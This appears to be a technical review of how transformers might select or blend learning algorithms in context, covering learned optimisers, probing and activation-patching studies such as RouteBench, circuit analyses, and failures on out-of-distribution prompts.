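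Results on other kinds of network were better. Across nine combinations of graph datasets and models, the learned rule averaged 76.5% test accuracy, compared with 73.8% for Adam. But an image model reached 32.5% with ordinary momentum, 31.1% with the learned rule and 27.6% with Adam, each measured when its validation loss was lowest. Adam with default settings was evidently a weak baseline on that task. Choi and colleagues say they used the default settings to test performance without tuning. That is a reasonable aim, but the comparison doesn't show whether the learned rule beats a tuned Adam.

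### Explicit choices and hidden ones

A formula from Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, helps to locate the difference between these systems and in-context learning. They write the prediction for a query $x$ from a dataset $D$ as

$$f_\gamma\big(x,\, g_\varphi(D)\big).$$

Here $g$ turns the dataset into something specific to the task, and $f$ uses it to make the prediction. In a learned optimiser such as Celo2, $g$ is the trained procedure that produces a model's weights, and $f$ is the model's fixed design. In ordinary in-context learning, $g$ only passes on the examples and all the learning takes place inside $f$, so no separate weight vector or named procedure has to appear. Mittal and colleagues note that it is hard to tell which of the network's activations represent the dataset and which belong to the prediction.

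The systems therefore differ in what an observer can read off directly:

| System | Direct output | What the designers fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| RL2CO | Name of an optimiser and number of iterations | Menu of four optimisers |
| POP | Step size for each coordinate | Gradient direction |
| Celo2 | Update for each parameter | Learning rate and processing of the update |
| Gradient-history optimiser | Weight for each stored gradient average | How to divide the history into periods |
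| In-context transformer | Prediction for the query | Network design and pretraining mixture |

Only RL2CO chooses from a list of complete algorithms. The other three optimisers adjust one rule continuously, much as the linear transformers of Vladymyrov and colleagues adjust their step size to the noise. Such an adjustment is not a switch between solvers, even when the step size or weight is visible.

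The optimisation systems also get feedback. After each decision, RL2CO's policy receives new loss values and can correct a bad choice. A transformer has to compute its prediction within a fixed number of layers, without feedback on whether it is right.

RL2CO shows that a learned controller can switch solvers, both between problems and during a run. On functions with several local minima, switching can also change the final answer, because different optimisers may end in different minima. RL2CO does not show that a transformer switches solvers within a forward pass, which has no controller giving instructions and no log of them. When RL2CO started with the wrong optimiser on the small classifiers, the mistake was visible in its schedule, but if a transformer applies the wrong ridge penalty, researchers have to infer this from its predictions or hidden states.

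## Finding the choice inside a network

A transformer that predicts well on several task families might contain a selection step, or it might adjust a single procedure to every prompt. Researchers can rarely tell which from predictions alone, so they also examine and alter the network's hidden states. This work concerns the choice of an estimator, whereas matching a network's layers to Newton's method only addresses which solver the network resembles.

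### What would count as evidence

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning*, set conditions that a model should meet before anyone describes it as selecting an algorithm. Its behaviour should change when the task family changes but the prompt format doesn't, and stay the same when only the format changes, such as the separators between numbers. It should also be possible to change the model's hidden states so that it behaves like a different algorithm and still gives good answers.

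To look for such a signal, researchers fit a linear model, called a linear probe, to one layer's hidden states while keeping the network's weights fixed. If the probe can distinguish the task families on new prompts, that layer contains information about the family, but later layers may not use it. For example, a prompt with outliers contains a few very large labels, so a probe could detect the outliers even if the network merely passed the labels along.

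Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers run the network on a source prompt and store part of its hidden state, then run it on a target prompt and insert the stored part at the same layer. Suppose the source has a sparse rule and the target has a dense one. If the inserted part encodes the choice of estimator, the network's prediction should roughly match the answer Lasso gives when fitted to the target's own examples. That answer generally differs from the correct answer to either prompt.

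Work on language models shows that a signal can be readable without affecting behaviour. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) distinguishes what a probe can decode from what changes behaviour, and *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports attention heads that have the expected attention pattern but no causal role.

### RouteBench

Zhang and Ma's benchmark, RouteBench, compares transformers with four estimators. Besides ridge regression and Lasso, these are Huber regression, which penalises large residuals less steeply than squared error does and so resists outliers, and nearest neighbours, which predicts from the labels of the examples most similar to the query. The benchmark has three contrasts, each between two task families:

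| Contrast | Family that favours ridge regression | Family that favours another estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Dense or sparse | Linear, all inputs count | Linear, 2 to 4 non-zero weights (Lasso) |
| Clean or heavy-tailed | Linear, well-behaved noise | Linear, heavy-tailed noise and outliers (Huber) |
| Global or local | One linear rule everywhere | Different slopes in different clusters (nearest neighbours) |

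A standard prompt contains 32 examples with 24 inputs each. The numbers appear as text, with randomly chosen precision and separators, so the format does not reveal the task family. Zhang and Ma trained five transformers from scratch, ranging from 44 million to 612 million parameters, on an even mixture of the contrasts. The training data never named the task family or the estimator.

A model's route is the estimator it appears to have used, inferred by checking which of the four gives the answer closest to the model's prediction. Route F1 measures how well the inferred routes agree with the best estimator for each task family. It runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both wrong assignments and missed ones.

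| Method | Error | Gap closed | Route F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed estimator (ridge) | 0.239 | 0% | 48.2 |
| Same blend for every prompt | 0.219 | 22.5% | 59.7 |
| Blend that depends on the prompt | 0.184 | 61.8% | 72.8 |
| Learned gate that picks one estimator | 0.176 | 70.8% | 77.9 |
| Transformer, 44M | 0.234 | 5.6% | 56.4 |
| Transformer, 167M | 0.182 | 64.0% | 77.6 |
| Transformer, 306M | 0.167 | 80.9% | 84.1 |
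| Transformer, 612M | 0.162 | 86.5% | 85.8 |
| Router with hand-computed statistics | 0.165 | 83.1% | 87.5 |
| Oracle | 0.150 | 100% | 100 |

The errors are normalised root-mean-square errors. "Gap closed" is a method's improvement over the best fixed estimator, as a share of the oracle's improvement over that estimator. For the 306M transformer it is $(0.239-0.167)/(0.239-0.150)$, or 80.9%.

The 306M model also meets the two behavioural conditions fairly well. Its route changed as expected in 85.9% of matched pairs with different task families, and stayed the same in 94.8% of pairs that differed only in form. Route F1 fell only to 81.6 when the problems were written in ordinary language, and to 79.7 with paraphrased wording. In a harder version where all four estimators are candidates at once, the model closed 75.7% of the gap.

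Some of this stability comes from the training data. When the 167M model was trained without random formatting, its error barely changed, from 0.182 to 0.184, but the share of format changes that did not change its route fell from 93.7% to 84.2%. Training without mixing task families in each batch lowered route F1 from 77.6 to 68.3.

### Why a fixed method falls short

Zhang and Ma give two short arguments for why a model has to adapt. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest lead that the best estimator has over any other on any task family. Each family on which a fixed estimator $j$ isn't the best then costs it at least $\gamma$, so its average shortfall from the oracle, or regret, is at least

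$$P(j \text{ is not the best estimator}) \times \gamma .$$

On RouteBench, ridge regression is the best choice for half of the prompts. The smallest lead is ridge regression's 0.026 advantage over Huber regression on clean data, so the guaranteed regret is only 0.013. The actual regret is about 0.084 because most of the other leads are much larger.

The other argument concerns a blend with the same weights for every prompt. Suppose that one estimator is exact on half of the prompts and off by $\Delta$ on the rest, and that a second estimator has the opposite pattern. A blend with weight $\lambda$ on the first is off by $(1-\lambda)\Delta$ on one half and by $\lambda\Delta$ on the other. Its average squared error is

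$$\frac{1}{2}\Big((1-\lambda)^2+\lambda^2\Big)\Delta^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta^2}{4},$$

with equality for an even blend. With $\Delta = 0.4$, the even blend is off by 0.2 on every prompt, and its squared error is 0.04.

This bound doesn't apply to a blend whose weights depend on the prompt, because $\lambda$ can be 1 for half of the prompts and 0 for the rest. The Bayes predictor behaves almost like this once the examples make clear which family is present. The argument therefore shows that a good model must adapt to the prompt, but not that it makes an all-or-nothing choice.

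The experiment doesn't settle this either. The prompt-dependent blend closed 61.8% of the gap, less than the larger transformers did. But such a blend can represent any choice among the four estimators, including the oracle's, so its lower score must come from how well it learned to set the weights. The router with hand-computed statistics on sparsity, outliers and locality closed 83.1%, which suggests recognising the family is the hard part.

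When Zhang and Ma gradually increased the share of outliers, the 167M model moved smoothly from ridge regression towards Huber regression. This fits a gradual change in weights, although abrupt choices on individual prompts could also look smooth when averaged.

### How far to trust the route scores

The nearest-answer rule assigns every prediction to one estimator, even when the model did not choose one. On prompt A from the opening example, Lasso predicts 3.00 and ridge regression predicts 4.54. If these were the only candidates, the rule would label a prediction of 3.7 as Lasso and one of 3.8 as ridge regression, although both are nearly even blends of the two. The rule is also unreliable when two estimators give similar answers. For the 306M model, route F1 was 94.8 on the quarter of prompts with the clearest assignments and 66.3 on the quarter with the least clear.

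Accuracy by itself also raises the score. The "correct" route is the estimator with the lowest error on that task family, so its answer tends to be closest to the truth, and an accurate model's answer will often be close to that estimator's, whatever method the model uses. In the results table, route F1 rises almost in step with falling error. Scoring the true answers as if a model had produced them would be a useful control, but Zhang and Ma don't report one.

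The baseline error of 0.239 comes from using ridge regression on all three contrasts. Lasso does better on the sparse contrast, Huber regression on the heavy-tailed one and nearest neighbours on the local one. Choosing the best fixed estimator for each contrast lowers the baseline error to about 0.215, and the 306M model then closes about 74% of the gap. This baseline benefits from knowledge of the contrast, but comparing the model with it isolates the model's ability to tell apart the two task families within each contrast.

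Several of the published figures are also hard to reconcile:

- An oracle that applies the best estimator to each family should have exactly that estimator's error. In the breakdown by family, it does worse on three of the six, with 0.180 on dense functions against 0.149 for ridge regression.
- The same breakdown implies an error of 0.172 for Huber regression on the heavy-tailed contrast, while the main results give 0.207. At 0.172, Huber regression alone would match the 306M transformer, which has an error of 0.173 there.
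- Ridge regression is always closest to itself, so its route should never change. The reported route changes as expected in 43.5% of matched pairs.

On the other two contrasts, the larger transformers beat every fixed estimator by margins that these problems probably don't explain. Small differences between methods are less certain.

### Reading the route and changing it

In the 306M model, probes for the route worked best in the middle layers, with an AUC of 0.91. The AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random case from one class above a random case from the other, so guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers shuffled the route labels, the best AUC was 0.51. A separate probe for the formatting template reached only 0.56, so the route signal is neither random nor mainly about format. It could still reflect features of the data, such as outliers, that the network represents but doesn't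 use to choose. Probing an untrained network of the same design would help test this.

For the patching experiment, Zhang and Ma paired prompts that favour different estimators. At the layer where the probe worked best, they replaced only the part of the hidden state along the directions linked to the route. They counted only cases where the model was not already using the intended estimator.

| Source of the patch | Changed to the intended estimator | Changed to another estimator | Answer quality kept | Increase in error |
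|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched prompt favouring the intended estimator | 73.8% | 9.7% | 96.7% | 0.012 |
| Random prompt | 18.7% | 21.5% | 92.8% | 0.031 |
| Prompt with the same route | 13.2% | 10.6% | 97.4% | 0.008 |
| Prompt with the wrong route | 24.5% | 39.8% | 91.9% | 0.037 |

The matched patch produced the intended change about three times as often as the best control, so the patched directions influence which estimator the prediction resembles.

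The small loss of accuracy is harder to interpret, because switching to the wrong estimator ought to make answers worse. In the breakdown by family, replacing the best estimator with its rival in the same contrast raises the average error from about 0.155 to 0.288. If 74% of the predictions had moved all the way to the rival's answer, the error should have risen by roughly 0.1, but it rose by only 0.012. Perhaps many predictions moved just past the midpoint between the two estimators, enough to change the route. Comparing each patched prediction with the intended estimator's exact answer would test this. Good answers after a patch show that it did little damage, but they aren't enough to show that the algorithm changed.

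Building a switch into the architecture doesn't cleanly separate the estimators either. Zhang and Ma also trained mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to one of several MLPs, called "experts". In the version comparable to the 306M model, 76.9% of the assignments at the query matched the estimator most often associated with the chosen expert. The error fell slightly, to 0.161, but the route became less stable when the format changed.

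### Two circuits in a small transformer

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied a network small enough to trace its computation from input to output. It was a two-layer transformer like those of Park and colleagues, trained on Markov chains with ten states, and it showed the same four strategies. It either recalled the training chains or inferred the next state from the sequence alone, and it could do each using single states or pairs of states.

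To find the circuit, or set of connections, that produces each strategy, Gibson and colleagues divided the network into components joined by 23 connections. They replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average over 512 sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. They kept the connections that mattered most, then disabled all the others at once to check that the remaining circuit still made similar predictions.

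Networks that infer the next state from pairs of consecutive states use an induction head, a circuit that spans two attention layers. The first layer gives each position information about the state before it. The second finds the positions that came right after earlier occurrences of the current state and averages the states there. In the sequence A, B, A, C, A, B, A, the current state is A, and the earlier A's were followed by B, C and B. The circuit therefore gives B a probability of about two thirds and C about one third, without needing stored transition probabilities for the chain.

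Networks that recall chains from pairs use a different circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. The first attention layer again supplies the previous state, and the first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence:

$$v = \frac{\lambda(s_0, s_1) + \lambda(s_1, s_2) + \dots + \lambda(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n}.$$

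The last MLP combines this average, the task vector, with the current state to predict the next state. The function $\lambda$ has to be nonlinear, so the circuit needs an MLP before the averaging step. If $\lambda$ were linear, the average would depend only on how often each single state occurs, and the information about pairs would be lost.

Gibson and colleagues then took the task vector from a sequence generated by chain A and inserted it into a sequence from chain B. The network predicted the next state from B's current state but used A's transition probabilities. They compared its predictions with those of a Bayes predictor that infers the chain from A's sequence and takes the current state from B's. This comparison is a stricter test than RouteBench's patching because it specifies the full prediction the patched network should make.

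They also found that the chain's identity was easier to decode from the task vector than pair frequencies were, at least when there weren't too many chains for the size of the network. The vector therefore seems to represent the posterior probabilities of the training chains, which are the weights in the Bayes predictor for recall.

### Separate mechanisms or one adaptive mechanism?

The two circuits are clearly different, but which one a network uses depends mainly on its training data and how long it trains, not on the prompt. With fewer than about 94 training chains, the networks learned recall directly and never formed an induction head. Above this threshold they formed one, and with enough further training recall could replace it. By extrapolation, recall would no longer replace the induction head beyond about 7,000 chains.

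The lower threshold depends on which circuit develops faster. When Gibson and colleagues made the network learn to attend to the previous state at a tenth of the normal speed, the threshold roughly doubled. When they gave the network the identity of each chain, which speeds up memorising, the threshold rose about tenfold. The upper threshold seems to reflect how many chains the network can store. The two thresholds help explain why some experiments show recall and generalisation competing on speed, while others show a limit on capacity.

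A single circuit in a trained network can adapt to the prompt. The task recognition head processes sequences from every training chain in the same way, and only the task vector changes. This circuit is not always limited to recalling training chains. In a simplified version without an induction head, it also learned to predict new chains, provided that training covered enough chains and the task vector had about 100 dimensions, one for each possible pair of states.

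The circuit diagrams have limits too. With 64 or 128 chains, the recall circuit needed many more connections to perform well, although patching the task vector still worked. Averaging over sequences could also merge circuits that the network uses on different prompts. In language models, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit traced on one variant of a task often fails on another.

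In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) give better evidence for separate mechanisms in one network. They trained transformers on three common tasks, which made up 90% of the prompts, and many rare tasks, which made up the rest. In one experiment, each task was a linear function of six inputs with its own weights. On the common tasks, hidden states in the middle layers were close to a weighted average of three task vectors. On new tasks, the useful information lay in directions almost perpendicular to these vectors.

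Yan and colleagues suppressed each set of directions in turn and measured how much of the benefit from the examples disappeared. These are the results for linear regression:

| Suppressed part of the hidden state | Benefit lost on common tasks | Benefit lost on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Directions of the task vectors | 83.6% | −1.0% |
| Perpendicular directions | 3.0% | 85.4% |

Each intervention damaged one ability and largely spared the other, while suppressing random directions had little effect. Recognising a familiar task and fitting a new one therefore depend on different parts of the network's hidden state. The researchers did choose the perpendicular directions by searching for those that most affected predictions on rare tasks, and they subtracted more than the whole component along them. But if both abilities had relied on the same directions, this would also have damaged predictions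 on common tasks.

Despite this separation, the network could carry out both computations on every prompt and combine them rather than switch between them. In another test, Yan and colleagues replaced the weights on the three task vectors with random ones. The predictions moved towards the corresponding blend of the three tasks, and their root-mean-square distance from it fell from 2.8 to 1.1. At least among familiar tasks, the internal signal therefore works more like a set of adjustable weights than a three-way switch.

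*How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* isolates a learning module in a transformer trained on problems where a fixed nonlinear function transforms the inputs before a linear rule applies. The researchers removed the network's first four layers and trained a single new layer to feed ordinary linear problems to the remaining ones. The shortened network was nearly as accurate as the best possible method, while a one-layer transformer on its own learned almost nothing. The upper layers therefore contain a linear learner that works without the original lower layers.

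A selector would also need several candidates and a way to weigh them. In both mechanisms that Bai and colleagues constructed, the network computes every candidate's answer before the choice takes effect. If a trained network worked this way, a probe should find ridge regression's prediction even on a sparse prompt where Lasso determines the output. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* reports signs of selection after fitting in a harder experiment with several possible input transformations, but only in some settings. Zhang and Ma probed for the route and the final answer, but not for rejected answers. Their transformers might therefore compute all four estimators and choose among them, or compute a single estimate that adapts to the data.

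## Where learned selection fails

Different mechanisms can produce the same predictions on familiar prompts but different ones on unfamiliar prompts, so failures are evidence of how a network chooses an algorithm. Researchers have provoked failures by changing the inputs, changing the function that generates the labels, or switching the rule partway through a prompt. A new kind of function tests which estimator the network chooses, while new inputs or larger labels mostly test whether it carries out the estimator it appears to have chosen.

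### Functions outside and between the training families

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, began with a case where selection works. They trained the 9.5-million-parameter design from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* on an even mixture of two families of linear functions with 20 inputs, one where all the weights are non-zero and one where only two are. After 16 examples, the model predicted about as well on each family as a model trained on that family alone. The models trained on a single family did badly on the other one.

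They then varied the number of non-zero weights. On very sparse or very dense functions, the mixed model's predictions were nearly identical to those of the matching specialist. With about four non-zero weights, its predictions fell between those of the two specialists.

This behavior is evidence against an all-or-nothing switch, and it also differs from that of the exact Bayes predictor. The training labels had no noise, so a rule with two non-zero weights must fit every example exactly to remain possible. If the true rule has four non-zero weights, no two-weight rule fits after a few examples, and the Bayes predictor drops the sparse family. The network seems to treat a two-weight rule that nearly fits as partial evidence for sparsity, as if the labels were slightly noisy.

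Blending did not work for function families that differ more. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a model on straight lines and cosine curves of a single input, and it predicted both well. Given weighted sums of a line and a cosine, it made reasonable predictions when one part dominated but erratic ones when both contributed substantially. On the same sums, a model trained only on lines at least came close to the line of best fit.

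The Bayes formula makes no prediction here, because neither family can produce such a function. Under the validation mechanism of Bai and colleagues, the error should stay close to that of the better candidate, so the erratic predictions count against a network that validates a fitted line against a fitted cosine. *From Approximation to Emergence* offers the explanation that if pretraining rarely covers the region between two families, the model has little evidence about which algorithm should apply there.

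Rarity within a family has a similar effect. The cosines in training had an average frequency of 1, and at most about 100 of the billion training prompts had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model handled uncommon frequencies but failed on these extreme ones.

### Falling back on a familiar family

In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined what a model does when it can't learn a new function. They trained separate GPT-2 models on linear functions, quadratic functions (a linear rule applied to squared inputs) and small ReLU networks, then tested each model on the other families. With enough examples in the prompt, each model's error approached that of using gradient descent to fit a function from its training family to those examples. For example, the model trained on linear functions did about as well on quadratic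 functions as a fitted linear rule.

The errors of the linear and quadratic models also peaked at exactly 20 examples, the number of weights. Least squares has the same peak because with 20 examples it can match every label exactly, so it distorts the weights to fit parts of the labels that its family cannot explain. The models were therefore probably computing something close to least squares, even though the labels followed an unfamiliar rule.

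A fourth model, trained on all three families, received four new kinds of function: square roots, cubics, sums of linear and quadratic functions, and networks with a sigmoid instead of a ReLU. Its error on each was close to that of the best specialist. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model selects the training family that best suits the prompt. But the ReLU specialist was the best on all four, so a model that treated every unfamiliar function as a ReLU network would have given the same results. A stronger test would use new functions that favour different families.

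Their theory extends the model of Lin and Lee, in which tasks form groups with typical weights and typical inputs. As the Bayes predictor reads a prompt, the weights of two groups $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change according to

$$\frac{\tilde\pi_\alpha}{\tilde\pi_\beta} = \frac{\pi_\alpha}{\pi_\beta}\,\exp\big(\Psi_{\text{inputs}} + \Psi_{\text{labels}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is a group's share of pretraining and $\tilde\pi$ its weight given the prompt. Wang and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, $\Psi_{\text{labels}}$ is not negative if the typical weights of $\alpha$ predict the prompt's labels at least as well as those of $\beta$. For long prompts, $\Psi_{\text{inputs}}$ favours the group whose typical inputs are closer to the prompt's.

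When the two terms conflict, familiar-looking inputs may favour the wrong group, as in the early ascent that Lin and Lee describe. Wang and colleagues ran their numerical checks on the Bayes predictor itself, so the checks confirm the formula but don't show that trained networks follow it.

These results suggest that a transformer selects from a limited set of function families rather than learning whatever function the prompt contains. However, a flexible family in that set, such as ReLU networks, can approximate many functions outside it.

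### Familiar functions with unfamiliar inputs

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, kept the functions linear and changed only the inputs. They trained a GPT-2-style model on prompts of up to 40 examples. Each input had 20 numbers, but all the training inputs lay in a randomly chosen 10-dimensional subspace, while the functions' weights came from the full 20-dimensional space. They then tested the model on inputs from the orthogonal 10-dimensional subspace.

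For least squares, this change makes no difference. With $G$ as the table of dot products between the examples' inputs, and $k$ as the list of their dot products with the query, the least-squares prediction (using the shortest weight vector) is

$$\hat y = k^\top G^{+} y ,$$

where $G^{+}$ is the inverse of $G$, or its closest substitute when no inverse exists. The formula contains the inputs only through dot products, which don't change when all the inputs rotate together. A rotation can carry the training subspace onto the other one, so to least squares the two sets of prompts are the same problem.

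The transformer did well in the training subspace and failed badly in the other subspace. When Hill and colleagues gradually moved the inputs from the first to the second, the error rose gradually too. They also checked whether the model was applying least squares to the part of each input that lay in the training subspace and ignoring the rest, but its errors did not match that method's.

Restricting the weights instead of the inputs led to very similar failures, but failure on new weights fits the Bayesian account while counting against plain least squares. If all the training functions have weights in one subspace, the Bayes predictor gives weights outside it zero probability and fails on them too. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) proves a matching result for linear attention. Even with unlimited examples, the error on new weights depends on their angle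 to the training subspace, and at a right angle the model does no better than always predicting zero.

Failure on new inputs is a problem for both accounts. When the weights are drawn from the full Gaussian distribution and there is no noise, the Bayes predictor is least squares for any inputs. But training only rewards a network for matching that predictor on inputs that occur in training, so the network can be close to ideal on those inputs and behave arbitrarily on others.

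### Would an approximate solver fail in the same way?

One reply is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can only approximate least squares, and an approximation works over a limited range. Trained transformers are approximate even on prompts like those seen in training. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, least squares reached zero error with 20 examples of a function with 20 inputs, while the transformer's normalised error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. Hill and colleagues also found that the transformer's errors were several orders of magnitude larger than those of least squares once there were enough examples to determine the weights.

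A shortage of layers cannot explain the failure on the new subspace, though. Plain gradient descent from zero weights also depends only on dot products, so it is equally accurate in both subspaces, even if it stops after five steps. Its predictions are proportional to the labels, so if all the labels become ten times larger, the squared error grows by a factor of 100 and the relative error stays the same.

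Trained transformers do much worse than that. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* tested a 12-layer transformer on problems with the same curvature as in training but solutions ten times larger. The squared error grew by a factor of about $10^8$.

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, found the same weakness with polynomials of one input. They trained models on coefficients between −1 and 1 and then widened the range, leaving the inputs unchanged. These are the squared errors for straight lines:

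| Largest coefficient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Share of the error from always predicting zero | 0.002% | 2% | 16% | 39% | 61% |
| Transformer without final normalisation | 0.0000044 | 0.025 | 0.63 | 5.11 | 35.98 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.000022 | 0.000094 | 0.00021 | 0.00067 | 0.0023 |

Kernel ridge regression, here with a polynomial kernel, is an approximate estimator whose predictions are proportional to the labels. Its error grows about a hundredfold from the first column to the last, as expected, while the transformer's grows about three-million-fold. An approximate estimator can therefore handle larger labels if its predictions scale with them.

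Naim and colleagues examined whether the architecture causes the errors on large coefficients. The last normalisation step before the readout limits the size of the hidden state, so predictions can't exceed a fixed bound. But a model they trained without this step did no better on large coefficients, so the bound alone does not explain the errors.

The effective context size, $1/\sum_j a_j^2$, measures how widely attention in the first layer is spread, where $a_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$. It equals the number of positions when attention is even, and 1 when a single position gets all of it. When the query lay far outside the training range, the effective size fell to about 1.8. Such narrow attention interferes with any method that sums over the examples, but flattening the attention did not fix the predictions, even in models trained with flattened attention from the start.

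The researchers report that the failure pattern remained even when they divided each prompt's labels by their own scale and multiplied the prediction by that scale afterwards. This is puzzling when only the coefficients change, because the rescaled prompt is then the same whatever the original scale, so the relative error should stay constant.

The reply's argument about a limited working range holds up better than its argument about depth. Training never tests how the first layer handles input directions that don't occur in the training data, so that layer may scramble them before any solver starts. Later layers may approximate multiplication only for numbers of the size seen in training. The experiments therefore rule out exact least squares and a solver whose only fault is stopping early, but they are consistent with a solver whose operations are accurate only within the training range.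 The error peak that Wang and colleagues observed supports this possibility, because their inputs were familiar and only the rule behind the labels had changed.

### A rule that changes midway

Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, changed the task within a prompt. They trained small transformers on linear and quadratic functions of two inputs, with one function per prompt. Each test prompt had up to 20 linear examples, then up to 20 quadratic ones, then a quadratic query. They also tested the opposite order.

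With no linear examples, three or more quadratic ones usually brought the error close to zero. Each linear example added at the start generally raised the error. Further quadratic examples lowered it again, but each one tended to help less than the one before.

Rød and colleagues did not compare the transformers with a conventional estimator, and such an estimator would show the same pattern. Suppose that a method fits one quadratic rule by least squares to the whole prompt. On average, the linear examples contribute nothing to the fitted weights but dilute the quadratic ones. With $n_l$ linear and $n_q$ quadratic examples, the weights shrink to about $n_q/(n_l+n_q)$ of their true values in long prompts, which leaves a relative squared error of about

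$$\left(\frac{n_l}{n_l+n_q}\right)^2 .$$

After 10 linear examples, 44% of the error remains with 5 quadratic examples, 25% with 10 and 11% with 20. Interference from the earlier examples therefore does not by itself show that selection has failed. It does count against the stronger idea that the network detects the change and discards the earlier examples, a behavior its training never rewarded.

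The order of training also affected recovery. Models that saw only linear functions in the first half of training and only quadratic ones in the second recovered fastest on quadratic queries, but they had partly forgotten linear functions, so they had less of a choice to make. Models trained on a random mixture throughout, the usual method in experiments on selection, recovered least. A third group, trained first on linear functions and then on a mixture, recovered better than the models trained on a random mixture throughout, without the first group's forgetting.

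### Correlated examples

Most of the theory assumes that the examples in a prompt are independent, but neighbouring items in real sequences often resemble each other. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, analysed linear regression with correlated inputs. For a simplified linear-attention model and a query unrelated to the examples, they derived that a prompt with $\ell$ correlated examples gives the same error as one with

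$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell$$

independent examples. Here $\rho$ is the noise variance and $k_2$ measures the correlation. It is 1 for independent examples and grows as the correlation gets stronger or lasts longer.

When the noise variance is 0.1 and correlation decays exponentially with distance, a prompt of 100 examples is equivalent to about 49 independent examples if neighbouring inputs have a correlation of 0.61. At a correlation of 0.82, it is equivalent to about 22. The formula also described softmax transformers well in experiments, but its derivation requires correlations that are short compared with the prompt.

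When the query was also correlated with the examples, the error fell, much more for softmax attention than for linear attention. Softmax attention can put extra weight on the examples most relevant to the query.

Letey and colleagues used only one task family, so their experiments don't test selection directly. Their result still matters for selection because guarantees such as those of Bai and colleagues depend on the number of independent examples. If 100 examples carry only as much information as 22 independent ones, a network that validates candidates will probably score those candidates less reliably than the guarantee suggests.

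### Too few layers or too few examples

A network with a fixed number of layers can solve problems only up to some condition number. The 12-layer model of Fu and colleagues handled a condition number of 100. If each layer does the work of three Newton iterations, as in their measurements, every further tenfold increase in the condition number requires roughly two more layers. A network with too few layers to finish solving least squares can look as if it had chosen ridge regression instead.

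Adding layers to a transformer reduces its error only up to a point. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* trained transformers of up to 64 layers on problems with five unknowns and 20 equations. At first, adding layers reduced the error faster than adding steps of gradient descent does. But 64 layers were hardly better than 32, and the squared error stalled near $10^{-8}$, about a million times higher than gradient descent can reach.

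The paper traces much of this to multiplication. It proves that one layer of single-head softmax attention cannot multiply numbers exactly. Even an eight-layer transformer trained only to multiply had an error of about $10^{-6}$. Such errors matter in numerical computing but hardly affect the choice among estimators for noisy data, where the noise is far larger.

When a prompt is short, no network can reliably tell which family of functions produced its examples. Yadlowsky and colleagues studied two families, dense functions and sparse functions with two non-zero weights. A sparse function can fit any two examples exactly, and with 20 inputs there are 190 pairs of inputs it could use. It takes at least three examples to rule out a sparse function, and more if the labels are noisy. Until then, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, the best predictor hedges between the families,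 so doing worse than an oracle that knows the family is not a failure of selection.

Learned selection can also fail because the network is too small. On the mixture of dense and sparse functions, a model with 0.2 million parameters did relatively poorly on both families. A model with 1.2 million parameters nearly matched the 9.5-million-parameter model on dense functions but did much worse on sparse ones. A network that is too small can therefore appear to select well if it is tested on only one family.

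### What helps

Adding the missing family to the pretraining mixture is the most reliable remedy. Yadlowsky and colleagues found that the model nearly matched a specialist on any family that made up a non-trivial share of the mixture, and that the small remaining gap shrank as the prompt grew.

Training on a wider range can also help a model handle cases outside the training mixture. Wang and colleagues showed this with a task that combines regression and lookup. The model had to estimate a linear rule that assigned each input to a class, then find that class's label among the examples. A hidden shift, different for each prompt, determined which label stood for each class. The researchers trained three models, on shifts of 100 to 200, 100 to 1,000 and 100 to 2,000, and tested them on shifts of 3,000 to 3,100. Only the model trained on the widest range did well.

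The benefit was limited to what varied in training. When the hidden rule was quadratic instead of linear, the model with the widest range of shifts did no better than the others. Training on more functions of the familiar kinds did not help with unfamiliar kinds either. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) distinguishes the number of training tasks from how much of the task space they cover. Training on many similar tasks can lead a model to a specialised solution that works only on new tasks of the same kind.

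Changing the architecture and training target can improve the solver. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* replaced softmax attention with polynomial layers, which can multiply exactly, and trained them to reproduce single steps of gradient descent. When applied repeatedly, one such model reached a squared error of about $10^{-13}$, and its error on unfamiliar targets was about 10,000 times smaller than the transformer's. However, this model was trained to carry out a given algorithm, so it did not have to select one.

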